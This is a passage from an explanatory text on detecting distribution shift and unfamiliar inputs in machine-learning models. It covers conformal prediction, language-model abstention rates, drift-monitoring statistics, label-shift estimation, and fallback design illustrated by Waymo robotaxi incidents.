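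### Do common detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues also object that neither softmax scores nor feature distances give the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. A softmax score measures uncertainty about which known label fits, and a feature distance measures how unusual the network's internal representation is. A familiar picture can have several correct labels, and an unfamiliar one can strongly match the features of a single class.

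Both errors appeared in their experiments. On ImageNet pictures with several correct labels, logit-based scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The energy score also had this problem, although it ranked the two animals correctly in the simplified table above. On pictures of striped textures, the scores did about as well as random guessing.

Several proposed remedies also fell short:

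- Larger models and training sets help, but not enough. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, to find the best result any feature-based detector could achieve. On difficult images, its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet images.
- Outlier exposure trains a model to be uncertain on a collection of example outliers. It improved detection on most tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images whose labels were still valid.
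- An extra "anything else" class worked only for things like its training examples. A model that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles as unfamiliar but not hamsters.
- An ensemble, a group of separately trained models, can measure uncertainty by how much its members disagree. As the familiar data grow, the members agree more, including on unfamiliar inputs.

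A model of how probable each input is isn't enough to identify unfamiliar inputs either. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. The values 1.5 and −1.5 are equally probable among familiar inputs. But 1.5 is about 2.7 times as probable among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, while −1.5 is about 150 times less probable. A detector therefore needs the unfamiliar distribution as well to tell the two values apart.

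*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), an earlier paper, supports part of this argument and qualifies another part. It proves that if engineers train the energy score with example outliers, the ideal result is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar data from those outliers. A score trained this way measures whether an input is unfamiliar, but only relative to the outliers the engineers chose. The hamster example shows what can happen when those outliers are unrepresentative.

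Krumpl and colleagues found that GRAM detects unfamiliar images about equally well whether or not the model classifies the familiar ones correctly. GRAM must therefore measure something other than uncertainty about the label, which also answers part of the objection. But a better score can't recover a difference that the network never learned, as in the example of the cats and dogs.

Li and colleagues are right that a high score doesn't establish that an input is familiar. Their argument is weaker against using these scores to decide when to abstain. Abstaining may be sensible on a familiar picture that contains both a cat and a dog, and an unfamiliar input that the model handles correctly doesn't need to be flagged. They recommend deciding first whether the aim is to detect new conditions or to work well in them.

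### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. For a miss rate α of 10%, a common version works like this:

1. Engineers take n labelled examples that the model did not train on, called the calibration set. For each one, they compute 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label.
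2. They sort these scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. With 99 examples, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new input, the software returns every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. Probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 therefore give a set of one label, and 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 give a set of two. The system can accept single-label sets and abstain on larger ones, but the guarantee applies to all the sets taken together, not to the single-label sets on their own.

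The guarantee is

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

If a new example comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a less accurate model produces larger prediction sets.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs. Suppose 98% of the calibration images are from daytime and 2% from night, as in the pedestrian detector's training data. The sets could contain the correct label for 91% of daytime images but only 41% of night images and still reach 90% overall. If 40% of the images in use come from night driving, coverage falls to

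0.60 × 91% + 0.40 × 41% = 71%

The argument about ranks fails under distribution shift, because the new scores no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration scores. When inputs belong to a new class, coverage can fall to zero. For example, the fox in the earlier table has no correct label among cat, dog and horse, and its logits would give a set containing only "cat".

Under covariate shift, engineers can weight the calibration examples by q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is an input's probability in use, not the threshold. This works like the reweighting described earlier and has the same limits.

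Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the miss rate after each input t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one set in ten misses. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches 10% however the data change, and after 10,000 inputs it must be within about one percentage point of that.

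This method needs the correct label soon after each prediction, which a lender or a hospital may not have. It also controls only the average error rate over time, so a system could leave out the correct label too often during a sudden change and compensate later with needlessly large prediction sets.

### Abstention by language models

A language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this ability with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The firm Artificial Analysis updated the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from before and after the update aren't comparable.

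Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it does not answer correctly. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, so these figures don't describe every setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate, for example, was 4% at medium effort.

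The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score implies that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly, so it answered more questions correctly than Carbon but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A low rate is not evidence of knowledge, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

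A model should guess less often when mistakes do more harm. The test's overall score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a correct one did good, the model should answer only when that chance exceeded 90%.

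An unfamiliar input is different from an unknown fact. A question about an obscure tax rule can use ordinary words in an ordinary form, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept it even if the model had never learned the rule. A question in an unusual format, on the other hand, may be easy to answer. A model can also give an outdated answer with high confidence. The earlier question about Lionel Messi's team is familiar, and the model learned an answer to it, so neither a check on the input nor the model's own uncertainty is likely to reveal that the answer has changed.

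## Detecting a shift across many inputs

Engineers can detect some changes, such as the rise in coughing patients in the influenza example, only by comparing many inputs. Drift monitoring does this by comparing batches of recent data with older data.

### From reference window to alarm

A typical monitor works in five steps:

1. Engineers choose a reference window, such as the training data or a month in which the model worked well.
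2. The software collects a current window, such as yesterday's requests.
3. It computes a statistic that measures how much the two windows differ.
4. It compares the statistic with a threshold.
5. If the statistic is above the threshold, it raises an alarm and an engineer investigates.

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) as the statistic. It divides a column of data into bins. If bin j holds a share qⱼ of the reference window and Pⱼ of the current one, then

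PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

For example, half of a bank's applicants used to be under 40, and now 70% are. The bins have moved from 50/50 to 70/30, so

PSI = 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.17

A population stability index from 0.1 to 0.25 is usually considered a small change, and a higher value a substantial one. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) trace this rule of thumb to a 1994 textbook. The index becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one window but not in the other.

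PSI depends on the reference window. If the split moved by one percentage point a month and the monitor compared each month with the previous one, PSI would stay below 0.0005 and the monitor would raise no alarm. A fixed reference window would show the full 0.17 after 20 months, but it could also raise alarms over ordinary seasonal changes.

### Other drift statistics

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test doesn't need bins. Let F(z) be the share of records with a value of z or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two windows:

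D = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_current(z)|

In the earlier house-price example, areas range from 50 to 200 m². If a tenth of the listings switch to square feet, their values all exceed 500. At z = 200, F is 1 in the reference window and 0.9 in the current one, so D is 0.1. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With a large reference window and n current records, the threshold for D is about 1.36/√n, so detecting this change takes about 185 listings.

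PSI and the KS test are usually applied to one column at a time, so they miss changes in how columns relate to each other. For instance, large houses might once have had many bedrooms and now have few, while the overall mix of areas and the overall mix of bedroom counts stay the same.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. A function k gives every pair of records a similarity between 0 and 1, and

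MMD² = average k within the reference window + average k within the current window − 2 × average k between the windows

If the three averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, MMD² is 0.2. The software shuffles the records between the windows many times and recalculates MMD² each time to find out how large a value can arise by chance.

Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) train it on half of each window and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than guess on average. With 200 test records, half of them old, guessing would produce 120 or more correct answers only about 0.3% of the time. Engineers can also examine the records the classifier most confidently labels as new to help find out what has changed.

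### How many inputs a monitor needs

Rabanser and colleagues altered handwritten digits and small photographs and tested methods for detecting the changes. The most successful method applied KS tests to the model's softmax outputs instead of the pixels. It detected 47% of the shifts using 100 images and 79% using 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. The classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones detected 21% of the shifts using 100 images and 67% using 10,000.

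Monitoring a model's outputs can miss a shift in its inputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how this can happen in credit models, where one change in the applicants may lower the predicted risk while another raises it, so the average prediction stays the same.

In November 2026, Almansour and Tonguz tested eight detectors from two open-source libraries on aerial photographs from a new collection, on which their classifier had lost accuracy. They used windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, and the detectors generally found the shift more often in larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps between the two F curves instead of taking the largest gap, had a high detection rate even with 16 images. Hellinger distance, which compares the shares in each bin, rarely detected the shift in small windows.

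This detection rate was measured only on shifted windows, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. The timings also leave out the wait for images to arrive. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs about a minute to fill a window of 64.

### False alarms

A monitor that runs 100 independent tests at the 5% level, perhaps one for each column, will almost certainly raise an alarm on a day when nothing has changed:

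1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. If a monitor tests 100 columns each day, testing each one at 0.05% keeps the chance of any false alarm that day below 5%, but each column then has to change more before the monitor detects the shift.

The usual thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) don't account for the number of records in the window. Even when the data have not changed, PSI averages about (k − 1)/n for k bins and n current records, provided the reference window is large. For 10 bins, that is 0.18 with 50 records and 0.018 with 500. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. PSI exceeded an alarm threshold of 0.2 on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and almost never with 250 or more.

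The KS test raised alarms on fewer than one day in 30, on average. That is surprisingly low, since 14 independent tests at the 5% level, one per column, would raise alarms on about half the days. The software may have applied a stricter level than Singh intended. The paper concludes that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but it reports the same counts with and without the correction.

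A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still miss a real shift. Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years, with 200 records a day. The KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the days, and MMD on none. MMD may have missed the shift because it compares whole records and only one of the 14 columns changed.

Stricter thresholds also delay the alarm. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this for clinical risk models, using windows of 1,200 patients. Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 standard deviations increased the average time between false alarms from 10 windows to 52. But the monitor detected 38 of 48 shifts instead of 41, and the average delay rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. The paper advises fixing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrating the monitor on the hospital's own patient data. It does not recommend a default threshold.

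With very large windows, a test can detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which is strong evidence of a change, although the PSI is only 0.0001.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Repeating a test also adds false alarms. A single test at the 5% level, run on fresh data every day, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that engineers can check as often as they like. It monitors the model's errors instead of its inputs:

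1. Before deployment, engineers use labelled data to calculate an upper bound U on the model's normal error rate. They also choose a tolerance ε.
2. As each new label arrives, the software updates a lower bound Lₜ on the average error rate since deployment.
3. It raises an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, so they all hold at once with a chosen probability. If the average error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which engineers set in advance. This is true no matter how the data change or how often anyone checks.

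The average error rate since deployment can hide a sudden change. Suppose U is 11% and ε is 5 points, so the alarm needs a lower bound above 16%. If the model has an error rate of 10% on its first 10,000 labelled cases and 30% after that, the average does not pass 16% until about 4,300 more labels have arrived. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This prevents old successes from hiding a new problem but makes false alarms more likely, so engineers judge it by the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change.

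### Detectable shifts and harmful shifts

A monitor may detect a shift that does not reduce the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects seen from angles of 0° to 175° and tested it on angles of 180° to 355°. Their tests easily detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. They even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the two sets lean slightly differently.

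One suggested way to check for harm is to label the records that the old-versus-new classifier rates most likely to be new, then measure the model's accuracy on them. This required labelling only one record in every 100 to 1,000. The most unusual records are probably also the hardest, so the model's accuracy on them may make a mild shift look worse than it is.

A harmful shift can also leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, and then unlabelled inputs alone aren't enough to detect it. For example, a lender might receive the same mix of applicants as last year while higher interest rates double the share who default. This is called concept shift. Because the mix is the same, any statistic computed from the applications has the same distribution as before, and a test at the 5% level will raise an alarm 5% of the time whether or not defaults have doubled. Monitoring the model's predictions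 doesn't help, because the model computes them from the same applications.

Estimating accuracy without new labels therefore requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. The reweighting described earlier assumes that P(y|x) has not changed, while methods for label shift assume that P(x|y) has not changed.

### Estimating accuracy under label shift

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model trained in August to detect pneumonia in X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have it. In January the model flags 5% of patients. Their method, the Black Box Shift Estimation mentioned earlier, works out how many patients really have pneumonia from the confusion matrix, which engineers measure on labelled data from before the shift. With invented figures for the model's accuracy, it could look like this:

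| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not flagged | 0.04% | 99.86% |

The model catches 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags about 0.04% of other patients. If these two rates have not changed, the new shares of flagged and unflagged patients satisfy

μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ

Here μ lists the new shares (5% and 95%), C is the confusion matrix, and w gives the factor by which each true class has grown or shrunk. The solution is about 83 for pneumonia and 0.92 for everyone else, so about 8.3% of patients now have pneumonia. The model's accuracy has fallen from 99.9% to

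0.083 × 60% + 0.917 × 99.96% ≈ 97%

The estimate uses no labels from January. It also shows that the model now misses about 3.3% of all patients, up from 0.04% in August.

The method has three requirements:

- P(x|y) must be the same as before. If a new X-ray machine caused the model to flag 5% of healthy patients, about 5% of all patients would be flagged with no change in pneumonia, and the method would still give 8.3%.
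- The old data must contain every class that occurs now, so the method can't measure a new disease.
- The matrix must be invertible, which here means that the model flags ill and healthy patients at different rates. If those rates differ by only 5 points, an error of 1 point in the share flagged becomes an error of 20 points in the estimated prevalence.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a version that uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes/no answers. Another approach, based on maximum likelihood, assumes those probabilities are correct, so poor calibration can make its estimates wrong.

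### A second model that predicts errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input, then monitor the share of inputs with a high predicted error. In tests on house price, bicycle rental, credit and health data, the second model predicted error size poorly (R² below 0.3) but still identified 40–90% of the cases with large errors. Usually, fewer than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

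The limit on false alarms holds only if the second model wrongly picks out low-error cases no more often in deployment than it did in calibration. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition. Concept shift remains a problem because the second model also receives only the inputs. If defaults double while the mix of loan applicants stays the same, its predictions don't change.

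### Combining a few labels with many guesses

Labels are often scarce rather than absent. In February 2026, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extended the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to use a few true labels and many labels guessed by another model. In its basic form, the estimated error rate is

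error on unlabelled cases, using guesses + error on labelled cases, using true labels − error on labelled cases, using guesses

If the three terms are 12%, 15% and 10%, the estimate is 12% + 15% − 10% = 17%. The last two terms correct for systematic mistakes in the guesses. Bad guesses can delay the alarm, but they don't weaken the limit on false alarms. The method also gives the guesses less weight when they have been unreliable.

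In the experiments, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor without labels raised no alarm. Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model that started to receive harder questions. Its average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Better guesses led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small labelling model.

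The extra data therefore shortened the delay by about 12–20% in the two main comparisons. The default setting allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay. The labelled cases must also be a random sample of current cases, which a lender does not have if it learns only whether approved applicants repay.

### Several monitors for toxic comments

A single measure of drift can miss a change in a small but important group of inputs. Xin and colleagues tested DriftGuard, which monitors the text as a whole, attacks on people's identity, the model's uncertainty, its toxicity scores and the toxic comments it misses. DriftGuard starts an update if any measure passes its threshold.

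On later comments from Civil Comments, the distance between the old and new text was 0.08, far below the threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments with identity attacks had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share that were toxic and missed by the model had risen by 1.2 points. Both changes exceeded their thresholds of 0.5 points. On DynaHate, the text distance was 0.28, again below the threshold, but the share of missed toxic comments was 13 points higher than on the original data.

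On Civil Comments, the two kinds of monitor that detected the change used human annotations of identity attacks and the correct toxicity labels. Every monitor that needed only the text or the model's outputs missed it. On DynaHate, the model's uncertainty and toxicity scores also crossed their thresholds, so a monitor that didn't need labels would have worked. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed reviews or weaker signals when labels don't arrive in time. Combining several monitors also increases the risk of false alarms, and these results don't show how often DriftGuard would start an update on unchanged data.

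### Separating a population change from a data fault

A drop in a music service's recorded activity can mean that users are listening less or that a database join has failed. In October 2026, Leest and colleagues showed that assuming the wrong cause can make an accuracy estimate worse than using no estimation method. They estimated a churn model's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of departing users it catches. The table gives the average error of each estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

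| What changed | Assuming the score is unchanged | Reweighting old data | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting treats users with zeros from the failed join as inactive and therefore likely to leave. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels, so it treats a real loss of interest as a recording error.

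Counterfactual model testing reproduces both the data fault and the change in users on old data with known labels. If a user's age is now missing in 60% of records, the software removes it from 60% of the old ones and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then reweights the old records to match the current users, using only the columns the fault did not affect. Running the model on these altered records gives an estimate of its current accuracy. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much a repair would help.

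Leest and colleagues added six kinds of fault to 15 prediction tasks. For the churn model with missing data, the method's estimate of the F1 score was off by an average of 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for reweighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. The method was usually the most accurate, but assuming no change worked slightly better for loan defaults with missing data.

In a 12-week simulation of the churn model, a failed join affected many records in week 6, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model. In week 8, the share of users who left nearly doubled and performance dropped sharply, but the method missed the drop. The faults were simulated, and in the main tests the software knew which faults were present, whereas a real monitoring team would first have to find them.

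### Responding to an alarm

An engineer's first task after an alarm is to check whether the data are correct. This includes checking whether joins succeeded, whether tables are up to date and whether the change began with a software release. Accurate data can also change in meaning. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender checks the credit records of the whole population for a marketing campaign. Everyone gains an extra credit enquiry, so a bank's model rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

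If a data fault caused the alarm, engineers should repair it and rerun the affected predictions where that is still useful. A repair can unexpectedly make a model's predictions worse. In week 12 of the churn simulation, updating an old table of user activity lowered the F1 score because the model caught fewer of the users who left.

If only the frequency of each outcome has changed, recalibrating the model may be enough, without retraining it. Engineers multiply the odds of each prediction by the ratio of the two factors in w. In the influenza example, infections rose from 5% to 30% of patients, so the factors are 6 for patients with influenza and about 0.74 for those without. This corrects the prediction for a coughing patient from 30% to 77%.

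If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the model needs retraining on new labels. The choice of retraining examples affects which mistakes it then makes. On DynaHate, DriftGuard's update greatly increased the share of toxic comments the model caught. But the figures Xin and colleagues report imply that the share of harmless comments it correctly let through fell from about 37% to 29%.

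Retraining on faulty data can make a model worse. Suppose 1,000 users of the music service are really inactive, and 60% of them will leave. A failed join then records zero activity for 4,000 active users, of whom 5% will leave. A model retrained on these records learns that a user with zero activity has a risk of

(600 + 200) / 5,000 = 16%

This looks like an improvement while the fault lasts, because the old model predicted 60% for all 5,000 users. Once someone repairs the join, only the inactive users have zeros again, and the new model predicts 16% for them when their real risk is 60%. Engineers can avoid this by excluding the affected records from training, keeping the old model and comparing it with the new one on data they have checked.

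If engineers can't find the cause, or new labels will take months to arrive, they may have to stop using the model for decisions where a mistake could do serious harm.

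## Fallbacks and operating limits, tested by driverless cars

A system that can't rely on its model has to fall back on something else, and that fallback can fail too. Driverless cars are a useful example because a car at speed can't just return an error message, and because American recall rules require manufacturers to describe safety defects publicly. Much of the record comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

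### Operating domains and minimal-risk conditions

An operating domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. For a car, it may cover types of road, speeds, weather and areas of a city. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve it. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the DMV approved a larger domain for the company on 21 November 2025.

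An operating limit works only if the system can detect when it applies. A car can follow a ban on night driving with a clock and a ban on freeways with a map. To follow a ban on flooded roads, it must recognise flood water or predict where it will collect, which may be as hard as any other part of driving.

When a trip can't safely continue, the car should reach a minimal-risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that makes a crash less likely. The remaining risk depends on where the car stops. It is very low if the car parks on a side street, but a car standing in a freeway lane may cause a crash.

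### The Simplex design

Nobody can check a large neural network's response to every possible input. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, bases safety on simpler parts instead:

1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A runtime monitor, a small program that checks the system while it runs, calculates whether a simple controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
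3. If it could, the system carries out the action.
4. If it could not, the simple controller takes over. Engineers have verified this controller in advance.

Suppose the simple controller only brakes, at a = 4 m/s², and takes τ = 0.5 seconds to respond. At speed v, the car stops within

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), this is 10 + 50 = 60 metres. The monitor therefore has to hand over control while a stationary obstacle is at least 60 metres away. If fog limits the sensors to 40 metres, no monitor can guarantee that the car will stop in time at that speed. The car would have to slow to 16 m/s (about 58 km/h), where it needs 8 + 32 = 40 metres to stop. Engineers can use the same calculation to set a speed limit for fog in the operating domain.

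The guarantee depends on the measured distance. If the monitor gets that distance from the same neural network that steers the car, an obstacle the network misses is also missing from the monitor's calculation. A braking formula also covers only collisions, so it can keep a car from hitting a traffic cone but not from driving between two cones into a closed lane.

### Choosing a fallback

The safest fallback depends on what has gone wrong and how many systems need help at once.

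| Fallback | Safer when | Riskier when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still is safe | The system blocks others, or many stop together |
| Continue with reduced function | A simpler rule covers the situation | The situation needs the missing function |
| Use old settings | The new settings are faulty | Conditions have changed since the old ones |
| Ask a person | There is time to wait and requests are rare | Many requests arrive together |

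A driverless car that slows down in fog keeps operating with reduced function. Another fallback is to return to old settings, such as the last-known-good files that Cloudflare now keeps, which protect against a corrupted update. A car could similarly use yesterday's map if the new one is damaged, but the old map would not show a lane that workers closed this morning.

Asking a person for help works until requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, the queue stays short. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes 200 requests are waiting. A new request then waits about five minutes.

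### Redundancy and shared causes

A second channel, such as another computer or sensor system, can take over when the first one fails. If each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to work) and the failures are independent, both fail together on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This changes a lot if some failures share a cause. Let p be each channel's failure rate and β the fraction of its failures that also disable the other channel. Then

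P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is about 0.0000008. Both channels fail together about once in 10,000 demands, about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third channel hardly helps if the shared causes disable it too. Reducing β to 1% lowers the rate to about once in 91,000 demands.

Two copies of one model make the same mistakes, so β for those mistakes is close to 100%. Separately trained models can also fail for the same reason if their training data have the same gaps. Suppose 1 demand in 1,000 involves an unusual roadworks layout that neither model met in training, and each model fails on half of these. Even if the models fail independently of each other on these demands, both fail on a quarter of them, or 1 in 4,000 of all demands. This is 250 times the rate at which two independent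 channels would both fail if each failed once in 1,000 demands.

A second channel that uses different information is more useful. For example, a list of planned road closures does not depend on a camera recognising a sign, but it won't include a lane that police have just closed after a crash.

When the cars in a fleet run the same software, a condition that one car mishandles is likely to cause errors in others nearby.

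### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases the car also sends the company's remote staff a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for their answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff advise the car but do not take control.

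According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that some lights had failed by noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

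By Waymo's account, requests for confirmation overloaded the fallback. The cars generally recognised the dark traffic lights and had a suitable rule for crossing the junctions, but some waited there for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step early in its deployment, and says it had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The management and software problems are hard to separate completely, because the cars' software determined when to send a request.

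In its filing, Waymo reported 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the figures don't show how many the backlog caused. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Its count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

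SFCTA also reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The surge in requests that caused the cars to fail also slowed Waymo's answers on the hotline that police and fire crews use to report blocked roads. Waymo declined to tell city officials how many cars it has for each remote operator, so outsiders can't estimate how large a surge the staff could handle.

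Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, which shortens the queue by removing some human checks. This could make crossings less safe, depending on how often the staff's answers used to differ from what the car would have done alone.

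### School buses and flooded roads

The blackout cars waited too long, but in two other cases Waymo's cars drove on when they should have stayed still. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then continued while the lights were still flashing. The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car was blocking the bus and moved the car on.

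These cars recognised the bus but responded wrongly. The feature was a dormant fault that the new predictions activated. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated the 3,067 affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, was investigating whether the update had failed. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

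A similar error occurred in a flood, where the software again recognised the condition but made the wrong choice. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio (Claims Journal, 2026).

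Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. On the day of the accident, it applied an interim remedy that narrowed the cars' operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This meant the cars did not have to make the right choice on reaching floodwater, but the remedy still depended on predicting the flood.

A month later, an empty car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. The Next Web reports that the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a warning, and that Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on such alerts. The operating limit failed because its trigger came too late, regardless of what the car detected.

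CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service on 18 November 2026 during heavy rain and local flooding. Suspending service across a whole region removes the need to identify each flooded road. It also stops many trips that would have been safe, and cars already on the road still need somewhere safe to go.

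### Freeway work zones

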